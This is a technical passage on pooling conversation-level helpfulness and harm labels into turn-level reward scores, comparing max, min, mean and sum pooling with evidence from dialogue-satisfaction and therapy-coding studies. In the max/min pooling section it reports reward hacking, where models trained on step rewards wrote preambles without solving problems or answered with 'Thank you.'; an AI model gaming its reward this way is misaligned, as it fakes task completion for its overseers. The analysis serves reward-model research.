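
Conversation B, the coding session whose third reply scored 0.3 for quality, was rated helpful by its user because the other four replies were good. The rule that one bad turn makes a conversation unhelpful would therefore mislabel it. The rule that one good turn makes a conversation helpful gives B the right label, but it uses only the best reply. Suppose the replies in another conversation, C, score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The third reply fixes a bug, while the others lead the user to edit the wrong file, install a package she doesn't need and undo a correct change. The maximum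 is 0.9 for both conversations. The mean is 0.74 for B and 0.30 for C, which is probably much closer to how the two users would rate them.

Real dialogues are also hard to reconcile with the first rule. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had five crowdworkers judge each of 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. The workers, who treated the recommender as an automated system, rated three of its replies for relevance and then scored the whole dialogue from 1 to 5. A dialogue counted as satisfactory if the majority rating was 3 or more. Only 46% of the replies in satisfactory dialogues got the top mark for relevance. Satisfactory dialogues also contained 43% of the irrelevant replies, a figure that would be close to zero if one bad turn were enough to spoil a dialogue. Irrelevant replies evidently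 do lower satisfaction somewhat, since 26 of the 40 dialogues were satisfactory and only 6 were clearly unsatisfactory, yet the satisfactory ones contained less than half of the irrelevant replies.

Relevant replies came from satisfactory dialogues 96% of the time, but this is weak evidence for the rule that one good turn is enough. Good replies tend to occur together, and a dialogue with three relevant replies counts three times, so we can infer little from the figure about dialogues like C, with one good reply among several bad ones.

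### What a single turn leaves out

The most familiar reason for these failures is that good turns make up for weak ones, whereas a harm reviewer would not excuse a harmful turn because other turns were good. The workers in the film study judged 53.5% of dialogues inefficient because the recommender made no suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges. Yet 64% of these were still satisfactory, and the workers' comments show that they forgave the extra turns as long as the user got a good suggestion in the end.

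*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) reports a similar pattern for very short replies, which users often dislike. In every conversation that continued for at least four turns after a reply of 20 words or fewer, the user ended up satisfied. Later turns may have made up for the short reply, but annoyed users are also less likely to stay for four more turns.

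Value can also accumulate without any one turn standing out. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) compared an ordinary assistant with versions that controlled the length of the conversation. On questions well suited to conversation, average satisfaction was 3.64 with the ordinary assistant and 3.44, 3.57 and 4.33 at length settings of 3, 5 and 7. Only the longest setting beat the ordinary assistant, and the evidence for that gain is modest ($p=0.041$). If the gain is real, plain averaging over turns would miss it too, because three replies of quality 0.8 have the same mean as seven.

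Sometimes a user succeeds only if several replies are all correct. A visa applicant may need the right form, the right fee and the right deadline, and get each from a different reply. If the deadline is wrong, the application fails and the two correct replies don't help him. This is the several-concepts assumption with "helpful" as the positive class. If correct replies score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the mean for this conversation is 2/3 and the maximum is 1.

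Siro and colleagues' regressions suggest that ratings of single turns miss something about the whole dialogue. Ratings of the turns' relevance and interestingness explained 58% of the variation in overall impressions. Four ratings of the whole dialogue, such as whether the recommender understood the user, explained 83%, and adding the turn ratings raised this only to 84%. The comparison somewhat favors the dialogue-level ratings, because the workers rated only three turns per dialogue, and because someone who has just formed a good impression of a dialogue is likely to rate it well on every dialogue-level question.

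Finally, people usually rate helpfulness on a scale, whereas the standard assumption produces only a yes or a no. Suppose a quality of $q$ corresponds to a rating of $1+4q$ on a five-point scale. Conversation B would get 3.96 from its mean and 2.2 from its minimum. If its second reply had been as poor as its third, the mean would drop from 0.74 to 0.64 and the rating to 3.56, but the minimum would stay at 0.3. A rule based on the worst turn therefore can't reproduce a difference that a user can easily express in a rating.

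Converting ratings to yes-or-no labels requires a partly arbitrary cut-off. The conversational-search study put it between 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, because users who gave 2 or less tended to describe serious problems, while those who gave 3 or 4 mostly wrote thanks or suggested small improvements. People also use the same scale differently. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes an automated judge that accounts for this by storing the average and distribution of each user's past scores and adjusting its predictions to them.

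### How often faults occur and how users rate the chat

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence linking single replies to ratings of whole chatbot conversations. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging about 30 messages each, and rated the quality of each conversation from 1 to 5. Other annotators then marked every chatbot reply for 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or showing empathy. The team computed the proportion of replies in each conversation that showed a given behaviour and measured how well it predicted the student's rating.

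The best predictors of a rating were the rates of behaviours related to emotional understanding, relevance and consistency, and of common-sense errors. Use of factual knowledge was a poor predictor. In regressions that combined several behaviours, empathetic replies and failures of empathy each added distinct information. Good turns therefore seem to raise a rating more than the absence of bad turns alone would, and a rule based only on bad turns cannot represent this effect.

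A yes-or-no rule would do badly here because faults are so common. Common-sense errors appeared in about 15% to 20% of the chatbots' replies. If errors were independent, over 90% of 30-message conversations would contain at least one, so a label for "any error of common sense" would hardly vary, like the any-turn harm label for companion apps. Students in a small pilot nevertheless gave these chatbots average ratings between 3.3 and 4.1.

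The proportion of replies with a fault is a mean pooling of yes-or-no turn scores. Finch and colleagues did not compare it with the worst reply or the last one, so their study shows that averages are informative about quality but leaves open whether they are more informative than the alternatives. The chatbots in the study also date from 2021. Current assistants make far fewer common-sense errors, and a single error may stand out more when the other replies are flawless.

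### When one turn does decide

Some mistakes ruin a whole task. If an assistant helps a student format her thesis for an hour and then gives her a command that deletes the only copy, the average quality of its replies doesn't matter. Booking a flight for the wrong month is a milder case. In both, the worst turn determines the outcome because its mistake leaves the user unable to use the results of the good turns.

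A single turn can also save a conversation by solving the one problem the user came with. Siro and colleagues found that a successful suggestion in the final turn had more weight than the turns before it. Workers cited success in the last interaction as a reason for their rating in 10.8% of their comments. One wrote that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end".

Many support chats combine the two cases. Let $a_t$ be 1 if turn $t$ solves the user's problem and $e_t$ be 1 if it contains a fatal error. A label for "problem solved and nothing broken" is then

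$$Y=\max_t a_t\cdot\bigl(1-\max_t e_t\bigr).$$

This formula follows from the wording of the label, not from data. It needs two scores per turn because an ordinary clarifying question neither solves the problem nor breaks anything. With a single quality score, that question would have to be rated somewhere between a turn that solves the problem and one that breaks something. The formula also doesn't account for the assistant repairing an error later.

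How often a conversation has a decisive turn depends on the task. A request to reset a password has one obvious decisive reply, but a conversation about whether to change careers may have none.

### Salient moments or the whole session: evidence from couples

Researchers have directly studied whether raters respond to isolated moments or integrate everything they see, but with recordings of married couples. The recordings come from a study of 134 distressed couples in therapy, who discussed a relationship problem for ten minutes at a time. Trained coders watched each session and rated each spouse from 1 to 9 on behaviours such as blame, acceptance and sadness. The session is the bag, and one spouse's speaking turns can serve as the instances.

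Lee, Katsamanis and colleagues (2012), in *Based on isolated saliency or causal integration?*, compared two accounts of how coders reach a rating. Under isolated saliency, one striking moment triggers the judgement, which multiple-instance learning can model. Under causal integration, the coder gathers evidence as the session unfolds. For this the team used a sequential probability ratio test, which in its standard form keeps a running total

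$$\Lambda_t=\Lambda_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p(x_t\mid\text{high})}{p(x_t\mid\text{low})}$$

and decides for "high" or "low" when the total crosses an upper or a lower boundary. Here $p(x_t\mid\text{high})$ is the probability of observing turn $x_t$ in a session with a high rating.

For behaviours that give a more positive impression, the coders appeared to gather information throughout the session, but for those that give a more negative impression, a single salient instance was enough to trigger their final decision. Helpfulness and harm labels differ in much the same way.

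This evidence about what the coders did is still indirect, because Lee and colleagues inferred the process from how well different models predicted the coders' ratings. A model can predict bag labels well even when its assumption about instances is wrong, as the musk data showed. The two accounts also overlap, since one extreme enough turn can push the running total over its boundary by itself.

An earlier study, *Automatic Identification of Salient Acoustic Instances in Couples' Behavioral Interactions* (Gibson, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2011), tried to locate the important turns. It kept 372 sessions with usable sound and described each speaking turn by 28 acoustic features. For each spouse and each of six behaviours, it used the 70 sessions with the highest ratings and the 70 with the lowest. Its method, diverse density, searches for points in the feature space that are close to at least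 one turn in each session of one class and far from every turn in sessions of the other. The method's formula for a positive session is a noisy-OR over turns. The best points become prototypes, and the classifier's input for each session is the distance from each prototype to the session's nearest turn.

The method classified 67.9% of sessions correctly using 26.8% of the possible prototypes, compared with 66.9% for a classifier that used them all. Guessing would give 50%. Gibson and colleagues conclude that models of some behaviours need to consider only the salient instances of those behaviours.

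But this is limited evidence about the coders. The prototypes come from the whole training set, so keeping a quarter of them doesn't mean that a quarter of the turns in a session matter. Both classifiers used the nearest turn in each session, so the study never compared a salient turn with an average over turns. The sessions also had no turn labels to check the prototypes against.

Averaged over both spouses, the method kept 27.6% of prototypes for acceptance, positive affect and humour, and 25.9% for blame, negative affect and sadness, so the asymmetry that Lee and colleagues found does not appear here either. The lowest share was 4.1%, for wives' humour, where accuracy was 52.9%, so those prototypes barely captured humour.

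Chakravarthula, Baucom and colleagues (2019), in *An analysis of observation length requirements for machine understanding of human behaviors*, came closest to comparing pooling rules. They studied 27 behaviours in 1,325 sessions from the same project, using transcripts instead of sound. A model scored overlapping windows of 3 to 100 words, and the team summarised each session's scores by their median, minimum or maximum. They then measured how well each summary correlated with the coders' ratings.

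The median did best for every behaviour in the positive and negative groups, the latter of which included anger and blame. The maximum did best for dominance and the minimum for withdrawal. Correlations averaged roughly 0.5 for negative behaviours and 0.4 for positive ones. A single outburst barely moves a median, so Chakravarthula and colleagues conclude that spouses express affect steadily throughout a conversation. They describe their findings as broadly in line with those of Lee and colleagues, but the two studies disagree on negative behaviours.

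The method may explain part of the disagreement. Speakers averaged 805 words per session, which gives 803 windows of three words, and the highest of 803 noisy scores is often the one with the largest error. One of the two models also learned from entire sessions grouped by their ratings, so every phrase in a session with a high anger rating counted as an example of anger. That training may favour the median, which summarises the typical window. The median's success therefore doesn't rule out that coders react strongly to single moments, although it does count against treating every negative rating as the result of one turn.

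Other studies of therapy recordings have either looked for informative moments or averaged over all the turns. *Multiple instance learning for behavioral coding* (Gibson, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2015) extended the search to words and visual cues. *Multi-label Multi-task Deep Learning for Behavioral Coding* (Gibson, Atkins and colleagues, 2018) averaged the predictions for each turn to label whole psychotherapy sessions.

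### Beginnings, endings and moods

Even where ratings behave like averages, the turns may not count equally. Psychologists have described a primacy effect, in which early information has more influence on an overall judgement, and a recency effect, in which the latest information has more. According to *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), the recency effect is stronger when people judge immediately. Under the related peak-end rule, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end.

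The evidence from dialogue is mixed. In the film study the final turn weighed most, but the conversational-search study found the opposite. It predicted a session's satisfaction $\hat S$ from the satisfaction $s_t$ with each of its $n$ turns:

$$\hat S=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Bigl[\lambda p_t+(1-\lambda)\frac1n\Bigr]s_t .$$

Here $p_t$ is a share of the weight that depends on one feature of the turn, such as its position, and $\lambda$ sets how far the weights are from equal. The test was to pick which of two conversations the same user had rated higher. Position improved the predictions more than reply length or the turn's own rating did, and the best weights favoured early turns.

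The tasks may account for the difference. A conversation about films tends to end when the user accepts a suggestion, so the decisive success often comes last, whereas a search may produce its main answer early. The search study also found that higher-rated turns should get more weight, which is the closest these data come to a peak effect. But the study suggests a more mundane explanation, that outside assessors' low ratings of turns were less reliable.

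A natural experiment with the socialbot Tartan is evidence that the way a conversation ends affects its rating. Some conversations stopped abruptly, while in others a goodbye script asked whether the user wanted to stop and exchanged a few pleasantries. *Tartan* (2018) reports higher ratings for conversations with the script and attributes the difference to the script because the two groups were otherwise indistinguishable. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) allows for an end effect by modeling Alexa users' ratings with both the average estimated turn rating and features of the last turn.

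For turn rewards, the order of the turns can matter as much as their quality. If the last reply in Conversation B counts double, the weighted mean is 0.77. Swapping the poor third reply with the last one lowers the weighted mean to 0.67, while the plain mean stays at 0.74. A model that assumes equal weights could fit the lower rating only by lowering some turn scores, although no reply has changed. Similarly, a scorer trained on Tartan's conversations could learn to score pleasantries as excellent replies.

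Some of the variation in ratings comes from the users rather than the assistant's turns. On a scale from 1 to 5, Tartan's users in a great mood gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher than unhappy users did. By comparison, improving B's poor reply from 0.3 to 0.9 would raise B's mean by 0.12, or about half a point on such a scale. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (2022) found that more agreeable users also give significantly higher ratings. These differences partly average out over many users, but they make any single rating a noisy measure of the quality of the turns.

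### How far therapy ratings carry over to chatbots

The ratings of couples differ from a chatbot user's rating in several ways that affect pooling. Trained coders followed a manual, and the studies averaged scores from at least three coders. The coders watched other people's conversations and judged how strongly a spouse showed one behaviour, not whether the conversation was useful. A chatbot user rates an exchange she took part in, usually without instructions, and knows whether the advice worked.

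Outside assessors and users judge conversations differently. In the conversational-search study, the assessors' grade matched the user's for only 33% of conversations on the five-point scale, and for 62% after the two highest grades were merged. Large gaps often arose because users were less patient with replies that were too short or too long. Agreement was somewhat better for single turns, at 39% and 68%.

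The therapy results therefore apply best to labels that trained reviewers assign by reading a transcript and following written guidelines. This describes many harm labels but few helpfulness labels. For users' ratings of chatbots, Lee and colleagues plausibly hypothesize that positive impressions build up over a conversation, but the results of Finch and colleagues deserve more weight because their raters had talked to the chatbots themselves.

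### Which helpfulness labels behave like averages

Overall ratings of quality, friendliness or clarity suit averaging best, particularly in open-ended conversations with many replies of similar importance, though some turns may need extra weight. A label for how much a student learned is closer to a sum, since a longer lesson can teach more. A label for whether the problem was solved is like a maximum over solutions if one reply can solve it, and fits the several-concepts assumption if the solution has parts. Whether the assistant made any factual error is a question about quality, but one error decides the label, just as one harmful reply decides a harm label.

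A thumbs-down is harder to classify, because one user presses it after a single command wipes his files and another after twenty vaguely disappointing replies. Both conversations get the same label in the training data, so any one pooling rule will be wrong for one of them unless the developer also asks the user why.

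## Max and min pooling

The most literal way to turn "one bad turn makes the conversation bad" into a pooling rule is to give the conversation the badness of its worst turn:

$$\hat y=\max(b_1,\dots,b_n).$$

Developers who score each turn's quality, $q_t=1-b_t$, instead of its badness, $b_t$, take the lowest score. This is equivalent to taking the highest badness score, since $\min_t q_t=1-\max_t b_t$. The training loss is also the same. For a bad conversation, the max-pooling loss $-\ln(\max_t b_t)$ equals the min-pooling loss $-\ln(1-\min_t q_t)$.

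Max pooling assumes that the worst turn alone determines the label. A conversation with one reply scored 0.8 gets the same prediction as one with nine such replies. Adding twenty harmless turns to Conversation A or shuffling its turns leaves its score at 0.80.

Max pooling also assumes that if any turn is bad, the highest-scoring turn is bad. If $b_t$ is the probability that turn $t$ is bad, the probability that at least one turn is bad is never lower than the largest $b_t$, and equals it only under this assumption. If two replies each have an independent 50% chance of being harmful, the conversation has a 75% chance of being harmful, but max pooling gives 50%.

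### The gradient reaches one turn

A small change to any score below the highest leaves the maximum where it was, so

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial b_t}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b_t \text{ is the highest score,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In Conversation A, labelled harmful, the third reply has the highest badness, 0.80, so it gets the whole shared factor of −1.25. The other four replies get zero, so A's label has no direct effect on them. If the reviewer had marked the conversation harmless, the factor would be $1/(1-0.8)=5$, still only for the third reply. One scorer produces all the scores, so raising the third reply's score will also shift the scores of similar replies elsewhere. If two turns tie, the software has to pick one or split the gradient.

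Max pooling corrects only the top-scoring turn in each training pass. For a harmful conversation with one witness, this is what a developer wants, as long as the top-scoring turn is the witness. For a harmless conversation it is wasteful, because the label implies that every turn is harmless, yet only one is corrected. Jia and colleagues list low sample efficiency and unstable training as the main reasons few people use max pooling, although it fits the standard assumption best.

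### How the rule distorts turn scores

If Conversation A's fifth reply were also harmful, repeating the third reply's advice more vaguely, its score of 0.05 would be badly wrong. Training would not correct that score, because the third reply already accounts for the label. *Deep Multi-instance Networks with Sparse Label Assignment for Whole Mammogram Classification* (2017) describes the same disadvantage in X-ray images, where max pooling learns only from the most suspicious patch. The scorer can still learn about vague harmful advice from conversations in which nothing worse occurs, so the damage is greatest for milder harms that usually accompany severe ones. If an assistant's insults nearly always come in conversations that also contain threats, a scorer can predict every label from the threats alone. Reinforcement learning with its scores would then not penalize the insults.

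A wrong choice of witness can also reinforce itself. Early in training the scores carry little information, so the real witness has about a one in five chance of scoring highest in a five-turn conversation and a one in fifty chance in a fifty-turn one. Suppose the reply "Sure, let's begin the scene" starts at 0.52 and the harmful reply two turns later starts at 0.50. The harmful label raises the first reply's score because it is the higher one, which puts it further ahead on the next pass. Jia and colleagues derive this effect for a softened maximum and show that it gets stronger as the rule approaches a true maximum.

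Harmless conversations can correct the mistake, but only if enough of them contain role-play openings. Zhang, Liu and Li illustrate the problem in *Robust Multi-Instance Learning with Stable Instances* (2019) with photographs labelled for whether they show a dog. Grass appears in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the others, so a classifier may rely on grass and then fail on photographs taken in winter. They propose inserting each suspect instance into many negative bags and checking how often the predicted label flips, since a real witness should flip it every time.

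Inserting a harmful turn to test a max-pooling model tells the developer little if the scorer sees each turn in isolation. The label flips exactly when the inserted turn's own score is above the cut-off, and the developer already had that score. The test could be more useful with a scorer that reads the surrounding turns, although a harmful reply pasted into a chat about gardening may make no sense there.

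Length causes a third distortion. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) points out that one high-scoring negative instance is enough to make max pooling misclassify the whole bag. If each harmless turn has an independent 1% chance of scoring above the cut-off, max pooling wrongly flags 4.9% of harmless conversations with five turns, 39.5% of those with fifty and 86.6% of those with 200. The hard-maximum probes that Kramár and colleagues tested had the same problem with tokens in long prompts. In a long harmful conversation, a harmless turn may also score higher than the real witness by chance, and training then raises the harmless turn's score.

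*Navigating the MIL Trade-Off* (Jafarinia, Hamdi et al., 2025) analyses a pooling rule that can be adjusted between the mean and the maximum. Near the maximum, the rule is more sensitive to a few positive instances but has weaker theoretical guarantees of accuracy on new data. The setting at which it switches between mean-like and maximum-like behaviour grows at most logarithmically with the number of instances.

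### A helpfulness rating loaded onto one reply

These distortions occur even when the label fits the assumption. Helpfulness ratings usually don't fit it, and min pooling makes a more systematic error on them. Suppose the user in Conversation B gave four stars out of five, which is a quality of $q=0.75$ if a rating is $1+4q$ stars. Min pooling predicts 0.3, the score of the third reply. With squared-error loss, the gradient is $2(0.3-0.75)=-0.9$ for the third reply's score and zero for the others.

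Training can remove the error by raising the third reply's score to 0.75. The scores become 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9, and the prediction matches the rating. But the user gave four stars because of the other four replies, despite the poor suggestion in the third, and min pooling has credited the third. The gap between it and the next-worst replies has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.05, so these scores would hardly discourage the assistant from making such suggestions.

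The opposite happens in a dull conversation. Suppose five mediocre replies score about 0.6 each and the user gives two stars, or 0.25. Min pooling lowers the lowest-scoring reply to 0.25 and leaves the other four at 0.6, even though all five share the fault. These errors partly cancel over many conversations, because the same scorer has to fit them all, but poor replies from good conversations will still tend to score too high.

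### The collapse onto the last prefix

Jia and colleagues found that max pooling can fail badly even in a setting designed to match its assumption. Their bags are worked solutions to mathematics problems, and their instances are prefixes of those solutions. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, so every prefix after the first positive one is also positive, and the last prefix has the same label as the whole solution.

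If a five-step solution has its first mistake in step 3, the true prefix labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 have the same maximum and therefore the same loss. For a correct solution, both patterns reduce to all zeros, so the loss is no lower for the scores that locate the mistake.

Jia and colleagues used max pooling to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a language model specialised in mathematics, on 445,000 solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. Averaged over 1,024 incorrect solutions, the predicted error probability stayed near zero through the early steps and rose sharply at the last one. The model's ability to find the first error in human-annotated solutions improved early in training and then collapsed, so an early check would have missed the problem.

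The gradient suggests how this happens. The last prefix is the easiest to judge because it includes the final answer, so in an incorrect solution it tends to have the highest score, and the gradient raises only that score. Earlier prefixes are corrected mostly in correct solutions, where any false alarm lowers their scores, so over time these scores fall towards zero.

This was a preliminary experiment with one model and one training set. When Jia and colleagues later compared several pooling rules under controlled conditions, they left out max pooling and focused on a softmax-weighted rule of their own. Their results show that the collapse can happen, but not how much worse max pooling generally is than other rules.

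A dialogue reward model built on a language model usually reads the whole history at each turn, so it could collapse in the same way. Going by the mathematics case, two conditions make this likely.

- **The scorer can recognise the last turn.** A scorer that reads from left to right doesn't know whether more turns will follow. If conversations in the training data stop at arbitrary points, any turn might be the last, and the scorer has to keep its score high at every turn after a harmful reply. A worked solution ends with an answer, though, and many support chats end with a goodbye or a message that the ticket is closed.
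- **The ending reveals more about the label than the harmful reply did.** Suppose an assistant recommends a dose of medicine that looks normal, and eight turns later the user writes that it made her ill. The label is easy to predict from the end of the conversation and hard to predict from the reply that caused the harm.

The collapse is less likely if the third turn contains plain instructions for poisoning a dog, because the label is then as easy to predict there as at the end. Developers can check for the collapse without turn labels by plotting the average turn score against position in harmful conversations, as Jia and colleagues did for solutions. Scores near zero until the last turn suggest it, unless the harmful replies do come last, for example because users leave once they have what they wanted.

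### The case for using the worst turn

If turns and conversations both use a cut-off of 0.5, max pooling flags a conversation exactly when it flags at least one turn, so a reviewer who receives an alarm can go straight to the reply that caused it. Averaging lacks this property, and would pass Conversation A despite its third reply.

Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2024) make the most detailed empirical case in *Position*, using microscope images of tissue. Each slide is a bag, its small patches are the instances, and the slide is positive if any patch contains tumour. Most recent methods for slides use learned attention. Liu and colleagues compared such methods with max pooling on Camelyon16, a breast-cancer dataset with 270 training slides and 129 test slides.

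They also added a misleading signal. They tinted 20% of the patches in healthy slides green in the training data, but tinted 20% of the patches in tumour slides in the test data. A model that follows the standard assumption should ignore the tint, because nothing in a healthy patch can rule out a tumour elsewhere in the slide.

| Method | AUROC for slides | F1 for patches | AUROC for slides, planted signal |
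|---|---|---|---|
| Plain max pooling (mi-Net) | 0.801 | 0.384 | 0.805 |
| Max pooling with added noise (FocusMIL) | 0.871 | 0.400 | 0.868 |
| Attention (ABMIL) | 0.805 | 0.157 | 0.007 |
| Attention plus a max-pooled branch (DSMIL) | 0.773 | 0.247 | 0.377 |

Plain max pooling and ABMIL were about equally good at classifying slides, but max pooling was more than twice as good at finding the tumour patches. With the planted signal, ABMIL ranked nearly every healthy slide above every tumour slide. Similarly, if harmless conversations in a dialogue model's training data often contained "please consult a professional", a model with attention pooling might treat that sentence as evidence of safety and overlook a dangerous reply next to it. Under max pooling, a low-scoring turn can't lower the conversation's score.

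However, the test covers only signals that mark negative bags. If the tint had been in the tumour slides during training, a model with max pooling could have learned to use the green patches as witnesses, just as it might with role-play openings. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare max pooling with plain averaging.

Their results on a second dataset, Camelyon17, are much less favourable to plain max pooling. They trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from two others. Plain max pooling had an AUROC of 0.507, no better than guessing, while ABMIL reached 0.788. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model memorising individual patches, which is easy under a rule that needs only one high-scoring patch per tumour slide. FocusMIL, which adds random noise to its description of each patch and trains on several slides at once, reached 0.872. With patch descriptions from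 a stronger pretrained image model, plain max pooling rose to 0.944, slightly above ABMIL's 0.926. Dialogue reward models also start from strong pretrained models, which should help, though a large language model can memorise a lot of text during training.

A separate argument for the worst turn comes from reinforcement learning, where the scores already exist and the developer has to decide how to use them. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on human labels for single steps of mathematical reasoning, then used it to train language models. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues credit every step up to and including the worst one with the lowest reward in the solution, and later steps with zero. An invented example shows the difference:

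| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Credit under the sum | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Credit under the minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, the bad third step gets positive credit because good steps follow it. A model can also raise its total by adding steps of a kind that scores well. Cheng and colleagues saw this when models learned to write introductory thoughts about a problem without solving it.

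Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. With the minimum, the average rose to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on the correctness of final answers alone, and training took about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. Adding checked final answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. These results support using the minimum when step scores are reliable. They don't show that min pooling can infer such scores from labels on whole solutions, because people had labelled the individual solution steps.

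Taking the minimum also delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At around step 270, models trained only on step scores began to answer problems with "Thank you." or nothing at all, and the reward model scored these answers highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model processing text from left to right, so its scores can't reflect that no solution will follow. Taking the minimum doesn't discourage such short answers, because an extra step can lower the lowest score but never raise it. In dialogue, an assistant rewarded only for its worst turn would likewise do best by ending the conversation early with a bland reply, so it also needs a reward for completing the user's task.

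## Mean and sum pooling

Under max pooling, one turn takes all the credit or blame for the conversation label. Mean pooling shares it equally among all $n$ turns, and sum pooling simply adds the turn scores:

$$\hat y_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}s_t,\qquad \hat y_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}s_t .$$

If each score is the probability that a turn is bad, the sum is the expected number of bad turns and the mean is the expected proportion. The sum can exceed 1, so it suits ratings, but predicting a yes-or-no label from it requires a further step, such as a logistic function.

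Xu and Frank's *Logistic Regression and Boosting for Labeled Bags of Instances* describes the assumption behind averaging as instances contributing "equally and independently" to the label. Each turn's contribution doesn't depend on the other turns, and improvements elsewhere can offset any weak turn. For example, if the quality of the third reply in Conversation B fell from 0.3 to 0.1, raising each of the other four by 0.05 would cancel the loss. Sum pooling assumes the same, and also that every extra turn counts. Both rules suit overall helpfulness ratings better than harm labels, which fits the evidence that people often weigh the whole conversation when they rate it.

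Xu and Frank also tried averaging the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the probabilities. This gives extreme scores more influence. Conversation A's badness is 0.22 under the ordinary mean and 0.14 under the log-odds version. If the third reply's badness rose from 0.80 to 0.999, the ordinary mean would rise to 0.26 and the log-odds version to 0.34.

### The same correction for every turn

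The derivative of the pooled value with respect to any turn score is $1/n$ for the mean and 1 for the sum, regardless of what the turn contains.

In Conversation A, labelled harmful, the shared factor under mean pooling is −4.55, so each of the five replies gets a gradient of −0.91. Training therefore pushes the four harmless replies toward "harmful" as strongly as the harmful third reply. Max pooling would give the third reply a gradient of −1.25 and the others zero.

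If the scorer computes badness with a logistic function, the gradient with respect to its raw output also depends on the slope $b_t(1-b_t)$. The third reply then receives the largest gradient, but the four harmless replies together still receive 63% of the total.

Training still raises the badness scores when they are already correct. Correct scores for A would be 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which have a mean of 0.2 and a loss of $-\ln 0.2=1.61$. The loss reaches zero only when all five replies have a badness of 1.

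Mean pooling handles ratings much better. If B's user gave four stars, or 0.75, the predicted 0.74 is almost right, and with squared-error loss each reply gets a gradient of only −0.004. Min pooling gave B's poor third reply a gradient of −0.9. In the dull conversation, where five replies score 0.6 and the user gives two stars, mean pooling lowers all five scores, which is correct because the replies share the fault. With a plain "helpful" label, though, each reply in B gets a gradient of −0.27, including the poor third one.

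### Scores drawn toward the label

Label inheritance, also known as single-instance learning, takes this equal treatment further by copying the conversation label to every turn and training an ordinary classifier on the turns. Xu and Frank's derivation shows that this is close to averaging. To fit an average over instances by boosting, their algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier on instances that carry their bag's label, each with a weight proportional to $1/n$. Without that weight, a forty-turn conversation would count eight times as much as a five-turn one.

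With enough data, a turn's inherited score approaches the proportion of conversations containing it that are good. Suppose "Sure, I can help with that" mostly opens password resets, 90% of which end well, while a careful diagnosis occurs in difficult cases, 40% of which end well. The pleasantry gets about 0.9 and the diagnosis 0.4, so an assistant trained on these scores would learn to prefer the pleasantry.

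Mean pooling fits all the turns together, so its bias is a little smaller. The following derivation shows how much. Let every conversation have $n$ turns, let a proportion $p$ of conversations be harmful, and let each harmful conversation contain exactly one harmful turn. If the scorer can tell harmful turns from ordinary ones, the harmful turns' score rises to 1, because they occur only in harmful conversations. With $u$ as the score of ordinary turns, the expected loss is

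$$L(u)=-p\ln\frac{1+(n-1)u}{n}-(1-p)\ln(1-u),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$u=p-\frac{1-p}{n-1}\quad\text{if } pn>1,\qquad u=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Ordinary turns should score 0. If half the conversations are harmful, mean pooling gives them 0.375 in five-turn conversations and 0.487 in forty-turn ones, while label inheritance gives them 0.444 and 0.494. Mean pooling can score ordinary turns 0 only if at most 20% of five-turn conversations are harmful, or 2.5% of forty-turn ones.

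This bias is therefore smaller when harm is rare. *Multi Instance Learning For Unbalanced Data* (2018) reaches the related conclusion that label inheritance is more resilient to statistical dependence between the instances in a bag when the classes are more imbalanced. Its evidence comes from synthetic data and from image patches labelled using captions.

### Contrast between conversations

In the derivation, the ordinary turns' scores are too high but well below the harmful turn's score of 1. Ordinary turns occur in both harmful and harmless conversations, so their scores are pushed both up and down, while harmful turns' scores are only pushed up. At the scores in Conversation A, a harmful label pushes each ordinary reply's score up by 0.91. A harmless five-turn conversation with a mean badness of 0.08 pushes each reply's score down by 0.22, so about four such conversations cancel one like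 A.

*Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2014) proves a general version of this for label inheritance. If positive instances never occur in negative bags, and every kind of negative instance occurs in negative bags at least some minimum fraction $\gamma$ of the time, then ordinary supervised learning on inherited labels can rank positive instances above negative ones, given enough data. In the paper's experiments, this approach often ranked instances very well but classified them poorly. A longer paper, *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, supports the result on 55 datasets.

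The derivation above shows how a model can rank turns well but classify them poorly. If 60% of five-turn conversations are harmful, label inheritance gives ordinary turns a score of 0.545. A cut-off of 0.5 then flags every turn in the dataset, even though the ranking is perfect.

Contrast fails when a harmless turn, such as a role-play opening, occurs only in harmful conversations. Even a few harmless role-plays may not be enough, because in Doran and Ray's proof the amount of data that guarantees a good ranking grows roughly with the fourth power of $1/\gamma$. Cutting $\gamma$ from 10% to 1% raises that amount about 10,000-fold, although this is an upper bound and real tasks may need far less.

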